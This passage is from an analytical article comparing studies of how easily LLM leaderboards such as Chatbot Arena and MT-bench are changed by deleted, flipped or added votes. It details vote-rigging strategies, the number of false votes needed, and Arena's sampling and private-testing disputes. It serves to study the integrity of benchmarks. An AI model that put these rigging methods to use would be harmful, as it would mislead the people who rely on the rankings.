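The percentage for Chatbot Arena is misleading in the other direction, because most of its votes compare two models far from first place and have almost no effect on which model leads. If the votes were spread evenly, about 6% would involve at least one of the top two models, compared with 60% on MT-bench. As a share of those votes, the deletions come to about 0.06% on Chatbot Arena and 4.6% on MT-bench. This 80-fold difference is still large, but the published percentages differ by a factor of nearly 800.

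### Experts or wide gaps

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. A simpler explanation is that it has few models and a clear leader. The factor of nearly 800 arises because MT-bench required 46 times as many deletions and its dataset is 17 times smaller, and the difference in dataset size has nothing to do with the quality of the votes.

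Reversing the top two models takes more deletions on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena, partly because GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude-v1 on MT-bench, while Chatbot Arena's top two were successive versions of the same model. In an earlier version of the analysis, which discarded ties, GPT-4 won 63% of its direct contests with Claude-v1, and the leader on Chatbot Arena won 55% of its contests with the runner-up. Vote counts have the opposite effect. The average model has fewer votes on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of one standard error would take slightly fewer deletions to reverse there.

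Several results count against expertise as the main cause. When AI judges replaced the experts, MT-bench still needed 40 deletions, far more than Chatbot Arena with either kind of judge. With the same experts, the boundary between second and third place needed only 13 deletions, according to Oyarhoseini and colleagues. On Chatbot Arena, removing close rivals raised the number of deletions needed from 2 to 63 without any change in who voted or what they asked.

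Expertise may still contribute, because careless votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the fitted gaps. The deletions imply that GPT-4 leads by roughly 48 points with the human experts and 29 with the AI judges, but the two kinds of judge may also have different tastes. A fair test would have experts and ordinary visitors judge the same pairs of answers, which neither paper does.

### Flips and added votes

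Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on seven of the nine datasets and also searched for votes to flip or add, up to 5% of each dataset. Their results are in the table beside the earlier ones. The results for added votes are from the version in which the adversary chooses both the pair and the winner.

| Dataset | Drops, Huang and colleagues | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Added votes |
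|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

On Chatbot Arena, nine added votes were enough to change the ranking even when the adversary could choose only which two models to compare. The model with the higher score always won, so none of the nine results would have looked odd. This weaker adversary could not change the tennis ranking within the 5% limit, and for basketball it needed 77 games instead of 55.

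The flips found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that added votes could change the leader on the three leaderboards they call robust to such votes, where no addition succeeded. On MT-bench, 46 flips changed the leader. No flip moves the gap between the top two models further than flipping a direct vote between them, and adding a win for the runner-up over the leader moves it at least about half as far. About 92 copies of that one added vote should therefore be enough, and the 5% limit allowed 167. By the same argument, about 24 copies should be enough on WebDev Arena, where the limit was 525.

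The failures probably occur because the search can add each combination of pair and winner only once. Six models form only 15 pairs, so the search soon runs out of useful votes. A real adversary can cast the same vote repeatedly, so the results for added votes make small leaderboards look more robust than they are.

Another of their experiments limits the adversary's choice of pairs instead. The adversary receives a stream of up to 120 pairs and tries to push a chosen model into or out of the top k. For each pair, it can choose a winner, record a tie or discard the pair. An adversary that chose outcomes by their influence on the gap at the top-k boundary needed about 74 actions on average, compared with 92 for an earlier vote-rigging strategy.

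### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers found the same number of deletions for three datasets and different numbers for the other four. Their published rules for handling ties are equivalent, so ties don't appear to explain the differences. Huang and colleagues use the doubled weights of Arena's older code, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues get the same effect by entering every vote as two rows. The numbers also differ for the basketball dataset, which has no ties.

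On Chatbot Arena, the papers seem to start from different fitted gaps. Flipping a vote moves the gap further than deleting it, so if two deletions can change the leader, two flips should do so too, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three. The random deletions also suggest this, because a lead that took five targeted deletions to reverse would have reversed in only 5 to 10% of the random trials, and the observed figure was 23%.

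A small difference in preparing the data could explain this. In the earlier version of Huang and colleagues' analysis, discarding ties raised the number of deletions needed on Chatbot Arena from two to nine. The two papers' copies of the Vision Arena data also differ by four votes. When the top two models are this close, the number of deletions needed depends on details that hardly affect the scores.

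The difference between 18 and 179 on WebDev Arena is too large for the same explanation. Twelve flips should correspond to roughly two dozen deletions, which is close to 18 but far from 179. The larger number may result from masking, which also inflated the estimated budget in the earlier four-model example. Flips largely avoid this problem because they leave the number of votes between each pair unchanged. The search procedure of Oyarhoseini and colleagues can also estimate the new gap from the original influences instead of refitting at every step.

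Masking requires a model with few votes, and the summary scores suggest that WebDev Arena has at least one. A limited number of targeted changes cut the total estimated variance of its models' scores by 42%, compared with 2.4% for Chatbot Arena. Such a large fall is hard to explain unless a few poorly measured models account for much of the total. If so, the 18 votes may have lifted a barely tested model into first place. Refitting the data with each set of deletions would show whether this conjecture is right.

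Where both papers fit the same data in the same way, the smaller number is the better estimate of the budget, because each number is an upper limit on it.

### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

Because Arena publishes intervals as well as scores, one could object that a careful reader would already treat the closest models as tied. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their test with Arena's older interval-based rank, which lets several models share first place, and counted any change in the group of models ranked first.

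Changing that group took 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena with human voters and 75 with AI judges. It took 125 on Vision Arena, 160 on WebDev Arena and 25 on Search Arena, down from 61. The MT-bench figures stayed at 92 and 40. Allowing for uncertainty makes the leader harder to replace, but Search Arena needed fewer deletions because a model can join the group without overtaking the leader. Its interval only has to overlap the leader's, and it may already be close to doing so.

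Some of these numbers are far above the minimum because the search chose votes for their effect on the scores, not on the intervals. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone. Deleting 18 votes put another model's score above it, which must also have made the two models' intervals overlap, so the 160 deletions are almost nine times as many as necessary.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a much harder condition, in which the lower-ranked model of a neighbouring pair must end up with its whole interval above the other's. In each dataset, they tested only the boundary where this condition was closest to holding, so the results do not concern first place.

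| Dataset | Boundary | Drops: scores, then intervals | Flips: scores, then intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 22nd and 23rd | 2, then 19 | 1, then 12 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 31st and 32nd | 1, then 31 | 1, then 17 |
| NBA basketball | 8th and 9th | 2, then 46 | 1, then 25 |
| Vision Arena | 14th and 15th | 4, then 43 | 3, then 33 |
| WebDev Arena | 12th and 13th | 3, then 342 | 2, then 23 |
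| ATP tennis | 8th and 9th | 1, then none found | 1, then 7 |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 2nd and 3rd | 13, then 62 | 7, then 33 |

They report that meeting the interval condition took 13 times as many actions on average as reversing the scores. This matches the average for flips, where the ratio ranges from about 5 to 25. For drops, it ranges from about 5 to 114. The ratio mostly reflects how close each pair's scores were at the start, since outside MT-bench one to four actions were enough to reverse them.

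The absolute numbers are more informative. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the gap between the two scores reaches about 2.8 times the gap's standard error. For two tied models with the average number of votes in the Chatbot Arena data, the square-root rule implies that this takes about 83 dropped votes or 42 flipped votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to drop only 19 or flip only 12, so at least one of their two models probably had far fewer votes than average. Their intervals may also be too narrow, if the calculation treats the two rows for each vote as separate votes.

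### Other boundaries and the whole order

Some lower part of a ranking is often easier to change than first place. On Chatbot Arena with human voters, Huang and colleagues needed 29 deletions to change the top three, 3 to change the top five, and 1 each for the top ten and top twenty. With AI judges, the numbers were 24, 9, 1 and 2. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found the top three hardest to change, which took about 120 added votes when the higher-scored model always won. A board of 64 models has 63 boundaries between neighbours, so some are almost certain to separate nearly tied models.

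The deletions that changed the top three were all losses by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, so they promoted the model the paper lists as sixth rather than the one in fourth place. The model closest in score to the top three may therefore not be the easiest to promote, since a model with fewer votes moves further with each deletion.

Changing the whole order is much harder. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 Chatbot Arena votes for their effect on Kendall's tau. Flipping them lowered tau to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Deleting 30 votes reversed about six pairs, and random changes had almost no effect. On the tennis data, flipping 30 matches, 11% of the total, brought tau close to zero.

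The overall robustness score averages three measures, which cover first place, total uncertainty and the whole order. MT-bench scores 0.662 and Chatbot Arena 0.656, although changing first place took 46 flipped votes on MT-bench and only three on Chatbot Arena.

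## Experiments that add false votes

A dishonest visitor to Arena can only add votes, and has far less choice than a researcher who can search the whole record for the most damaging votes to delete or flip. The platform picks the two models, so most pairs don't include the model that the visitor wants to move. It also hides their names until after the vote, so the visitor has to recognise the models from their answers. The honest votes stay in the record, so the false votes have to outweigh them.

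This last obstacle matters most for upsets. Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data because both votes recorded the new leader's losses to a much weaker model. An adversary who can only add votes could give the same model a false win over a similar opponent, but that result is already likely under the fit, so the score hardly moves. Voting for a weak model when it meets the rival works better because it creates an upset.

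### Votes and interactions

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack of this kind on 1,670,250 past votes covering 129 models. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who deleted votes.) Each interaction pairs two models drawn almost uniformly. The adversary tries to move one target model, which it is assumed to recognise with 95% accuracy. It votes for or against the target when the target seems to be present, and otherwise doesn't vote. The simulation refits the scores after every 1,000 interactions and records when the target reaches each new rank. It leaves out bot detection and Arena's other countermeasures. Arena's developers, who supplied the simulation software and co-wrote the paper, knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

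| Target and starting place | Votes on record | Move | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | 14,514 | down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | 14,514 | down to 5th | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp, 2nd | 20,071 | up to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd | 77,509 | up to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd | 77,509 | down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
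| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | up to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | up to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13b, 129th | 2,443 | up to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| Llama-13b, 129th | 2,443 | up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Llama-13b, 129th | 2,443 | up to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The number of false votes needed to move a model depends heavily on how many honest votes it already has. Pushing GPT-4o down one place took almost six times as many false votes as pushing ChatGPT-4o down one, but in both cases they came to about 4% of the votes the model already had. Models at the bottom have few votes, and moving them took on average about 30% as many false votes as moving models at the top. Llama-13b climbed 50 places with 1,304 false votes, which is small compared with the leaderboard's total but more than half the number the model already had.

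The number of false votes needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 false votes to pass the model directly above it, but 2,367 to pass the next one too.

In their abstract, Huang, Nasr and colleagues say that changing the leaderboard takes "roughly a thousand votes", which they count separately from interactions, or prompts sent. With 129 equally likely models, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 pairs, so the adversary sends about 64 prompts for each useful vote. Moving ChatGPT-4o to second place took 35,000 interactions, which would take someone sending one prompt a minute for eight hours a day about ten weeks. The present leaderboard has 427 models. If all were equally likely, a given model would appear in about one pair out of 214, and 557 votes would take about 119,000 interactions.

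The published vote counts also seem to leave out votes that the adversary casts by mistake. The assumed 5% error rate applies in both directions, so the adversary sometimes believes that the target is present when it isn't. Over 35,000 interactions, these false alarms would produce about 1,700 mistaken votes, three times the 557 votes in the table. But nearly all the published counts are close to 2/129 of the interactions, which is too low to include the mistaken votes. An adversary with this accuracy might therefore have to cast well over 2,000 votes to move ChatGPT-4o down one place.

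Mistakes in recognizing the target model do little to slow the attack, because the mistaken votes are spread across many models and mostly cancel out. Raising Llama-13b by 50 places took 80,000 interactions with perfect recognition, 85,000 at 95% accuracy and 100,000 at 90%. The adversary's choice of what to do when the target seemed absent also made little difference. Abstaining, voting at random and declaring a tie each brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place after 192,000 to 206,000 interactions.

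### Voting on every pair

An adversary who abstains on 98% of pairs misses most of the chances to influence the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strategy that considers every pair. For each one, the adversary chooses the response (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) that would most improve the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it. If that higher-ranked model is in the pair, a false loss lowers its score. Most votes between other models barely change the gap between the two scores, but the effects add up because the adversary chooses the direction of each vote.

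The simulation used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, with 90% as the existing record and the rest set aside to represent other visitors' votes. In the idealised version, the adversary knows every model's name, all models are equally likely to appear, and nobody else votes. Across six target models, an adversary who used every pair raised the target about 10 places with 20,000 interactions. Strategies that tried to influence the ranking only when the target appeared raised it about 4. The next table gives the average gain for runs of different lengths, and its figures for the narrower strategy are for the version that abstains on all pairs without the target.

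| Interactions | Places gained, voting on the target only | Places gained, voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The attack did almost as well without the vote file, when the adversary used only the published scores and estimated the effect of each vote with an Elo update. Voting on every pair raised the target about five places even when the simulation never showed the target.

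Relaxing the other ideal conditions reduced the gains without removing them. When the adversary couldn't recognise the models in half of the pairs, voting on every pair gained 4 to 6 places and voting on the target alone gained 2. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other visitors reduced the gains by about one place on average. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and realistic recognition errors, the version that used the vote file gained about five places, and the version that used only the published scores gained about three.

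Models near the top of the leaderboard typically gain fewer than ten places. When Min and colleagues repeated the idealised test on 22 better-known models, 20,000 interactions raised the target model by only 2 places on average with votes on every pair, and by about 1 with votes on the target alone. GPT-4o-mini stayed fourth under every strategy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth at best. The top models have more votes than most, and the gaps between them are often wider than in the middle of the board, where a small rise in score can move a model past several others.

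### Hundreds of votes or tens of thousands

Both papers describe their attacks as needing hundreds or about a thousand votes, yet their simulations involve tens of thousands of interactions. This is confusing partly because the papers define a vote differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes on pairs that include the target, whereas Min and colleagues count every pair the adversary sees, even when the adversary abstains. Their 20,000 "votes" for the narrower strategy include only about 310 votes on the target.

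With this difference removed, the better strategy depends on whether prompts or votes are scarcer. Over 20,000 interactions, voting only on the target takes about 62 votes and 4,000 interactions for each place gained. Voting on every pair takes 2,000 interactions for each place, but the adversary has to vote in nearly all of them, so it needs half as many prompts and about 32 times as many votes. Voting on every pair would therefore work better on a site that limits prompts. Voting only on the target would work better on a site that examines or limits votes, unless the site also checks how often the user abstains.

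Min and colleagues write in their abstract that rigging "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a ranking. The shortest run they tabulate used 5,000 votes to gain five places, or 1,000 votes a place. Hundreds may be enough to gain one place where scores are close together. But even the easiest moves in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues took about 10,000 interactions, so a figure in the hundreds is consistent with their results only if "votes" means votes on the target model.

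### Smaller datasets

The same number of false votes can change the rankings much more in a smaller dataset. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added up to 10,000 votes to a public Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They assumed that the adversary could identify the models and tried two strategies on random pairs. The greedy strategy, like that of Min and colleagues, is to check which outcome would help the target model most. The simpler strategy, which requires no refitting, is to vote for the target when it is in the pair and otherwise for the weaker model.

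The greedy strategy raised models by up to 20 places and moved 23 of the 55 up by more than ten. The simpler strategy raised models by at most 15 places, but it put fifteen into the top five, compared with eight for the greedy one. This is probably because rewarding the weaker model in every pair compresses the range of scores, which narrows the gaps at the top enough for the target's own false wins to lift it into the top five. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models that started in second to fourth place were the hardest to move.

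These gains look larger than those in Min and colleagues' simulation, although the adversary cast half as many votes, because the dataset is smaller. With 55 models, about 364 of the 10,000 random pairs include the target, and an average model already has about 3,600 votes. On a balanced leaderboard, a false win over a third model adds about 2/n logits, where n is the number of votes the target already has, so 364 false wins would add about 35 points. In Min and colleagues' dataset, 20,000 interactions include about 310 votes on the target, but an average model has about 23,000 votes, so the same calculation gives less than 5 points.

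Fleisig and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size. When the false votes stayed at 10% of the total, the number of places gained hardly changed, so the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew in proportion to the data. The influence formula predicts this when the gaps between models stay fixed. However, the test's design partly guaranteed this result, because the larger datasets were random copies of the existing votes, which preserve the original gaps, even those that are only noise.

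If the same proportion held for Arena's 9.2 million text votes, a change that took 2,000 false votes in this dataset would take about 185,000. The number of places gained could differ a lot, because the scores of Arena's 427 models are closer together. In a regression on the results for the 55 models, the best predictor of how many places a model could gain was the number of models up to 50 points above it, so places gained are a poor measure of how much an attack distorts the scores.

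### Careless votes

Some bad votes come from visitors who don't care which answer is better, rather than from people trying to promote a model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) studied the effect of these indifferent votes in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced a share of the outcomes with random ones, and tracked three of the models. The random outcomes replaced honest ones, so the experiment is closer to flipping votes than to adding them.

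| Model | Original place | After 10% random votes | After 10% adversarial votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved two of the three models by five places, one up and one down. Such votes narrow the gaps between models' scores but don't favour any particular model. Chance largely determines which models then rise or fall, so repeating the experiment with different random votes could well move other models.

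In the adversarial version, the false votes favour the target, and all three models rose when 10% of the votes were adversarial. That percentage probably overstates how many outcomes changed, because the three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, so a random tenth of the dataset contains fewer than about 600 votes involving any of them. At 1% adversarial votes, two of the models rose by two or three places, but Llama-2-7b-chat fell by two, even though every false vote involving it was in its favour. Changes of two places in this dataset can evidently happen by chance.

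Zhao and colleagues also tested whether automated votes could get through to the live site. In October 2024 their program sent 100 prompts to Arena and voted on the answers, choosing a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

### Testing the influence formula

The simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues gives enough detail to check whether the influence formula predicts the number of false votes. Suppose a model has n votes and has won a share p of them, counting ties as half wins. If its opponents are similar in strength and their scores stay fixed, the votes contribute about n · p(1 − p) to the diagonal entry of the Laplacian L for that model. A false loss has a residual of −p. Dividing one by the other shows that the loss lowers the score by about

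p / (n · p(1 − p)) = 1 / (n(1 − p)).

By the same argument, a false win raises the model's score by about 1/(np). At p = ½, both changes equal 2/n, as in the balanced leaderboard. For a model that wins more than half of its votes, a false loss changes the score more than a false win because a loss is more surprising. Closing a gap of Δ logits should take Δ · n(1 − p) false losses by the higher model or Δ · np false wins by the lower one.

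The prediction requires the scores at the time. On August 14, 2024, ChatGPT-4o had 1,314 points and led Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp by 17, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). Neowin's *OpenAI's new chatgpt-4o-latest model re-claims the No.1 position in LMSYS Chatbot Arena* gives Gemini's score as 1,297. For third and fourth place, the test uses the September scores of GPT-4o (1,285) and GPT-4o-mini (1,273), from Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*. It also assumes p is 0.6 for all four models, the win rate of a model whose typical opponent is about 70 points weaker.

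| Move | Gap in points | Predicted false votes | Simulated false votes | Predicted ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 17 | 570 | 557 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 3rd | 29 | 970 | 748 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 4th | 41 | 1,370 | 1,315 | 1.0 |
| Gemini, 2nd to 3rd | 12 | 550 | 454 | 1.2 |
| Gemini, 2nd to 4th | 24 | 1,110 | 1,230 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 12 | 2,140 | 3,125 | 0.7 |
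| Gemini, 2nd to 1st | 17 | 1,180 | 696 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 2nd | 12 | 3,210 | 903 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 1st | 29 | 7,760 | 1,668 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 4th to 1st | 41 | 2,730 | 1,880 | 1.5 |

The predictions for false losses (the first six rows) are within about a third of the simulated counts. The near-perfect match for ChatGPT-4o's fall to second place is partly luck, because the prediction depends on the assumed win rate, p. The formula would predict 710 false losses at p = ½ and 430 at p = 0.7.

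Differences in scores and opponents could easily explain errors of this size. The simulation ran on deduplicated votes, so its scores may differ from the published ones by a few points, and the September scores add to the uncertainty. A three-point difference is a quarter of the 12-point gap between Gemini and GPT-4o. The simulation also draws opponents almost uniformly from all 129 models, while the recorded votes may involve stronger opponents on average. A false loss to a weak model is more surprising than the formula assumes, so fewer false losses should be needed.

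The formula's predictions for false wins are too high by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, and inaccurate scores cannot be the whole explanation. The order of Gemini and GPT-4o can be reversed by raising GPT-4o or by lowering Gemini. Both methods have to close the same gap, so its size does not affect the ratio of false votes they need. The formula predicts that raising GPT-4o takes 5.8 times as many false votes as lowering Gemini, because GPT-4o has far more votes on record and false wins have less effect than false losses. In the simulation it took only twice as many. For the formula to produce that ratio, both models would need a win rate of about 0.34, which is impossible to reconcile with their places near the top, since models there are favoured against almost every opponent.

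Uniform sampling makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because most of the false wins would be over weak opponents, and those wins are even less effective than the formula assumes. The mistaken votes explain a little of the discrepancy, because they lower strong models with short records more than GPT-4o, which has a long one. But over the 110,000 interactions that took GPT-4o to first place, a 5% rate of false alarms would lower ChatGPT-4o by only about one point out of the 29.

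Some of the simulated counts may be wrong. For GPT-4o-mini's rise to third and second place, which the comparison above leaves out, the paper lists 1,236 and 1,401 false votes but only 24,000 and 30,000 interactions, which should contain about 370 and 470 votes on the target. Rerunning the simulation and recording the scores after each batch would show whether the formula or the published counts are wrong. Until then, the formula is a reasonable guide to the number of false losses needed, but it probably overestimates the number of false wins.

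The same calculation, applied to a later leaderboard, shows that it takes far more false votes to move a model that already has many votes. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,451 points on 54,137 votes, a Claude Opus 4.1 model at 1,446 on 21,340 and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 model at 1,445 on 6,312. With p = 0.6 again, pushing Gemini below Claude Opus would take about 620 false losses, slightly more than ChatGPT-4o needed in 2024, although the gap is less than a third as wide. Raising Claude Sonnet above both would take only about 130 false wins, because it was new to the board and had few honest votes to outweigh.

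## The effect of unequal sampling of models

Corrupted votes can easily change the score of a model with few honest votes, and a model's vote count depends mostly on how often and for how long Arena shows it to visitors. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, unequal exposure only makes some scores less certain, and therefore easier to change. If they don't hold, the choice of opponents and prompts can change the ranking even when every vote is honest.

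### How Arena chooses pairs

Arena's founders proposed in 2024 that the site should favour pairs with uncertain results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, quote the rule, which makes a pair's chance of appearing proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)).

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is the variance of its results. The difference is how much one more vote would shrink the standard error of the pair's win rate. For large n it is close to √v / (2n^1.5), so a pair with four times as many votes as another appears one eighth as often. In a test by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, 12 votes chosen in roughly this way narrowed a model's confidence interval by 0.2 to 0.5% on most datasets, while 12 random votes narrowed it by less than 0.1%.

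Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the rule in early 2025. Under Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models usually had equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models could appear more often. Arena has since replaced that wording with a more general reference to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Unreleased models also take up some of the appearances. Every pair must include at least one public model, but only 20% of pairs must include two public models.

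Arena adds new models quickly, including 13 to the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone. It retires older ones when, for example, the developer withdraws them, a newer version exists, or several companies offer something better and cheaper. A retired model gets no new votes, but its old votes stay in the record. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retirements from June 15, 2025, after Singh and colleagues criticised the lack of one.

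### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues audited 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its competitors. For each company, they calculated the largest share of a single day's comparisons that included any one of its models, using comparisons they collected between January and March 2025. This share was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. They collected only about 5,800 comparisons in those three months, or roughly 65 a day, so the highest daily figures partly reflect chance, but the tenfold difference between Reka and Google or OpenAI is too large for chance to explain.

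Over the whole period, the differences between individual models were smaller. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data (about 0.5% per model), 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% (about 0.4% each), and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% (about 0.2% each). Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88 to 89% of the models in each of the two open groups.

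Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also said that the share of open models was 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the paper. Most of this difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's other category of open models brings its total to 38.6%.

The dispute over private testing matters more for first place. Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants and publish only one, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If a developer picks the variant with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck. The researchers simulated this gain and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much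 the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Also, if the chosen variant really is better, the resulting gain in score is not an error in the ranking.

Arena estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above its true score. An 11-point gain is larger than the present 7-point lead at the top of the text leaderboard, although Arena called such gains minimal. For a model with 3,000 votes, it has the same effect as about 95 false wins.

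The gain fades as new votes arrive, because only the votes cast before the choice are biased. About half of it remains after another 3,000 votes. Arena first planned to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes.

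Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena's vision leaderboard. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about ±21, so the 17-point difference is well within chance, as Arena noted. Chance alone could therefore move a model several places in that part of the leaderboard.

### The model with fewer votes sets the budget

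If two models have nᵢ and nⱼ votes against many well-connected opponents of similar strength, the effective resistance between them is about 4/nᵢ + 4/nⱼ. A false direct vote moves their gap by half of that, so closing a gap of Δ logits takes about

Δ / (2/nᵢ + 2/nⱼ) = Δ · nᵢnⱼ / (2(nᵢ + nⱼ))

added votes. The table applies this to a gap of 5 points.

| Votes on each model | Standard error of the gap, in points | Added votes needed |
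|---|---|---|
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 9.0 | 22 |
| 3,000 and 50,000 | 6.5 | 41 |
| 26,500 and 26,500 | 3.0 | 191 |
| 50,000 and 50,000 | 2.2 | 360 |

The budget in the second row is close to its maximum for a model with 3,000 votes. Even if the other model had unlimited votes, 43 corrupted votes would be enough, because the adversary can close the gap by changing only the newcomer's score. The second and third rows have the same total number of votes, but the budget is almost five times as large when those votes are divided evenly.

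Sampling new models more often is therefore an efficient way to protect the ranking. Another 1,000 honest votes on the newcomer in the second row would raise the budget from 41 to 53, whereas another 1,000 on the established model would raise it by less than a tenth of a vote. Sampling leading models more often also makes first place harder to change, regardless of its effect on fairness between companies. Lower-ranked models lose protection because they share the remaining samples.

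Sampling a new model more often also helps a dishonest visitor encounter it. If all 427 models were equally likely to appear, the visitor would need about 9,200 prompts to cast 43 false votes for one of them. If the new model appeared in 34% of pairs, the visitor would need about 130. Honest votes would also arrive faster, so the visitor would have to act early, and later votes would gradually dilute the effect.

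In the simulated attacks in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the lowest-ranked models were easy to move because they had few votes, not because their scores were unusually close. Moving one of the bottom five models by one place took an average of 176 false votes, about a fifth as many as for the top five. But relative to the votes each model already had, the bottom five needed more false votes, about 5% compared with 3% for the top five.

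Min and colleagues varied how often the target model appeared during an attack. When it appeared at 90% of the uniform rate, voting only on pairs that included it raised it by five places. The gain fell to three places at 50% of the uniform rate and to one place at 30%. Voting on every pair raised the target by nine, eight and six places at the same three rates.

Showing a model less often protects it only if it already has a long record of votes. On a live site, a model shown less often receives fewer honest votes as well as fewer false ones, and the two effects roughly cancel. The simulation seems to suggest broader protection because it gave the target the same record of past votes at every rate.

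### When one score per model is not enough

So far, unequal sampling has affected only the precision of the scores. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether the Bradley–Terry model itself holds on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They labelled related models before looking at any votes, then let the gap between two related models count for more or less than the gap between unrelated ones:

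log-odds that i beats j = k · (θᵢ − θⱼ).

For unrelated models k is 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted value was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive contests with the smaller Llama 3 8B, although results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a comparison between them depends more on the few details in which they differ and less on voters' tastes.

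These values leave out ties, which are more common between related models. When ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena, k falls to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A set of 2025 votes on newer models showed effects in the same direction but was too small to measure each one precisely.

When k differs between pairs, a model's fitted score depends on which opponents it has faced. Suppose results against other models put a new version 100 points above its predecessor. Under Arena's tie rule, direct votes between the two imply a gap of about 119 points. If a share f of each version's votes are against the other, the fit raises the new version by about 19f/(1 + f) points and lowers the old one by the same amount. If f is about one fifth, the new version gains just over 3 points, enough to pass a rival 3 points above it even if every vote is honest.

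If 427 models were equally likely to be sampled, f would be 1/426 and the gain only 0.04 points. The effect can therefore reorder models only if Arena pairs relatives far more often than chance would. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for it hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. The correction mainly changes the odds between relatives, which the plain scores put about 9% too close to even. This error matters to a developer deciding whether a new version is an improvement, but matters little to readers who want to know which model is first.

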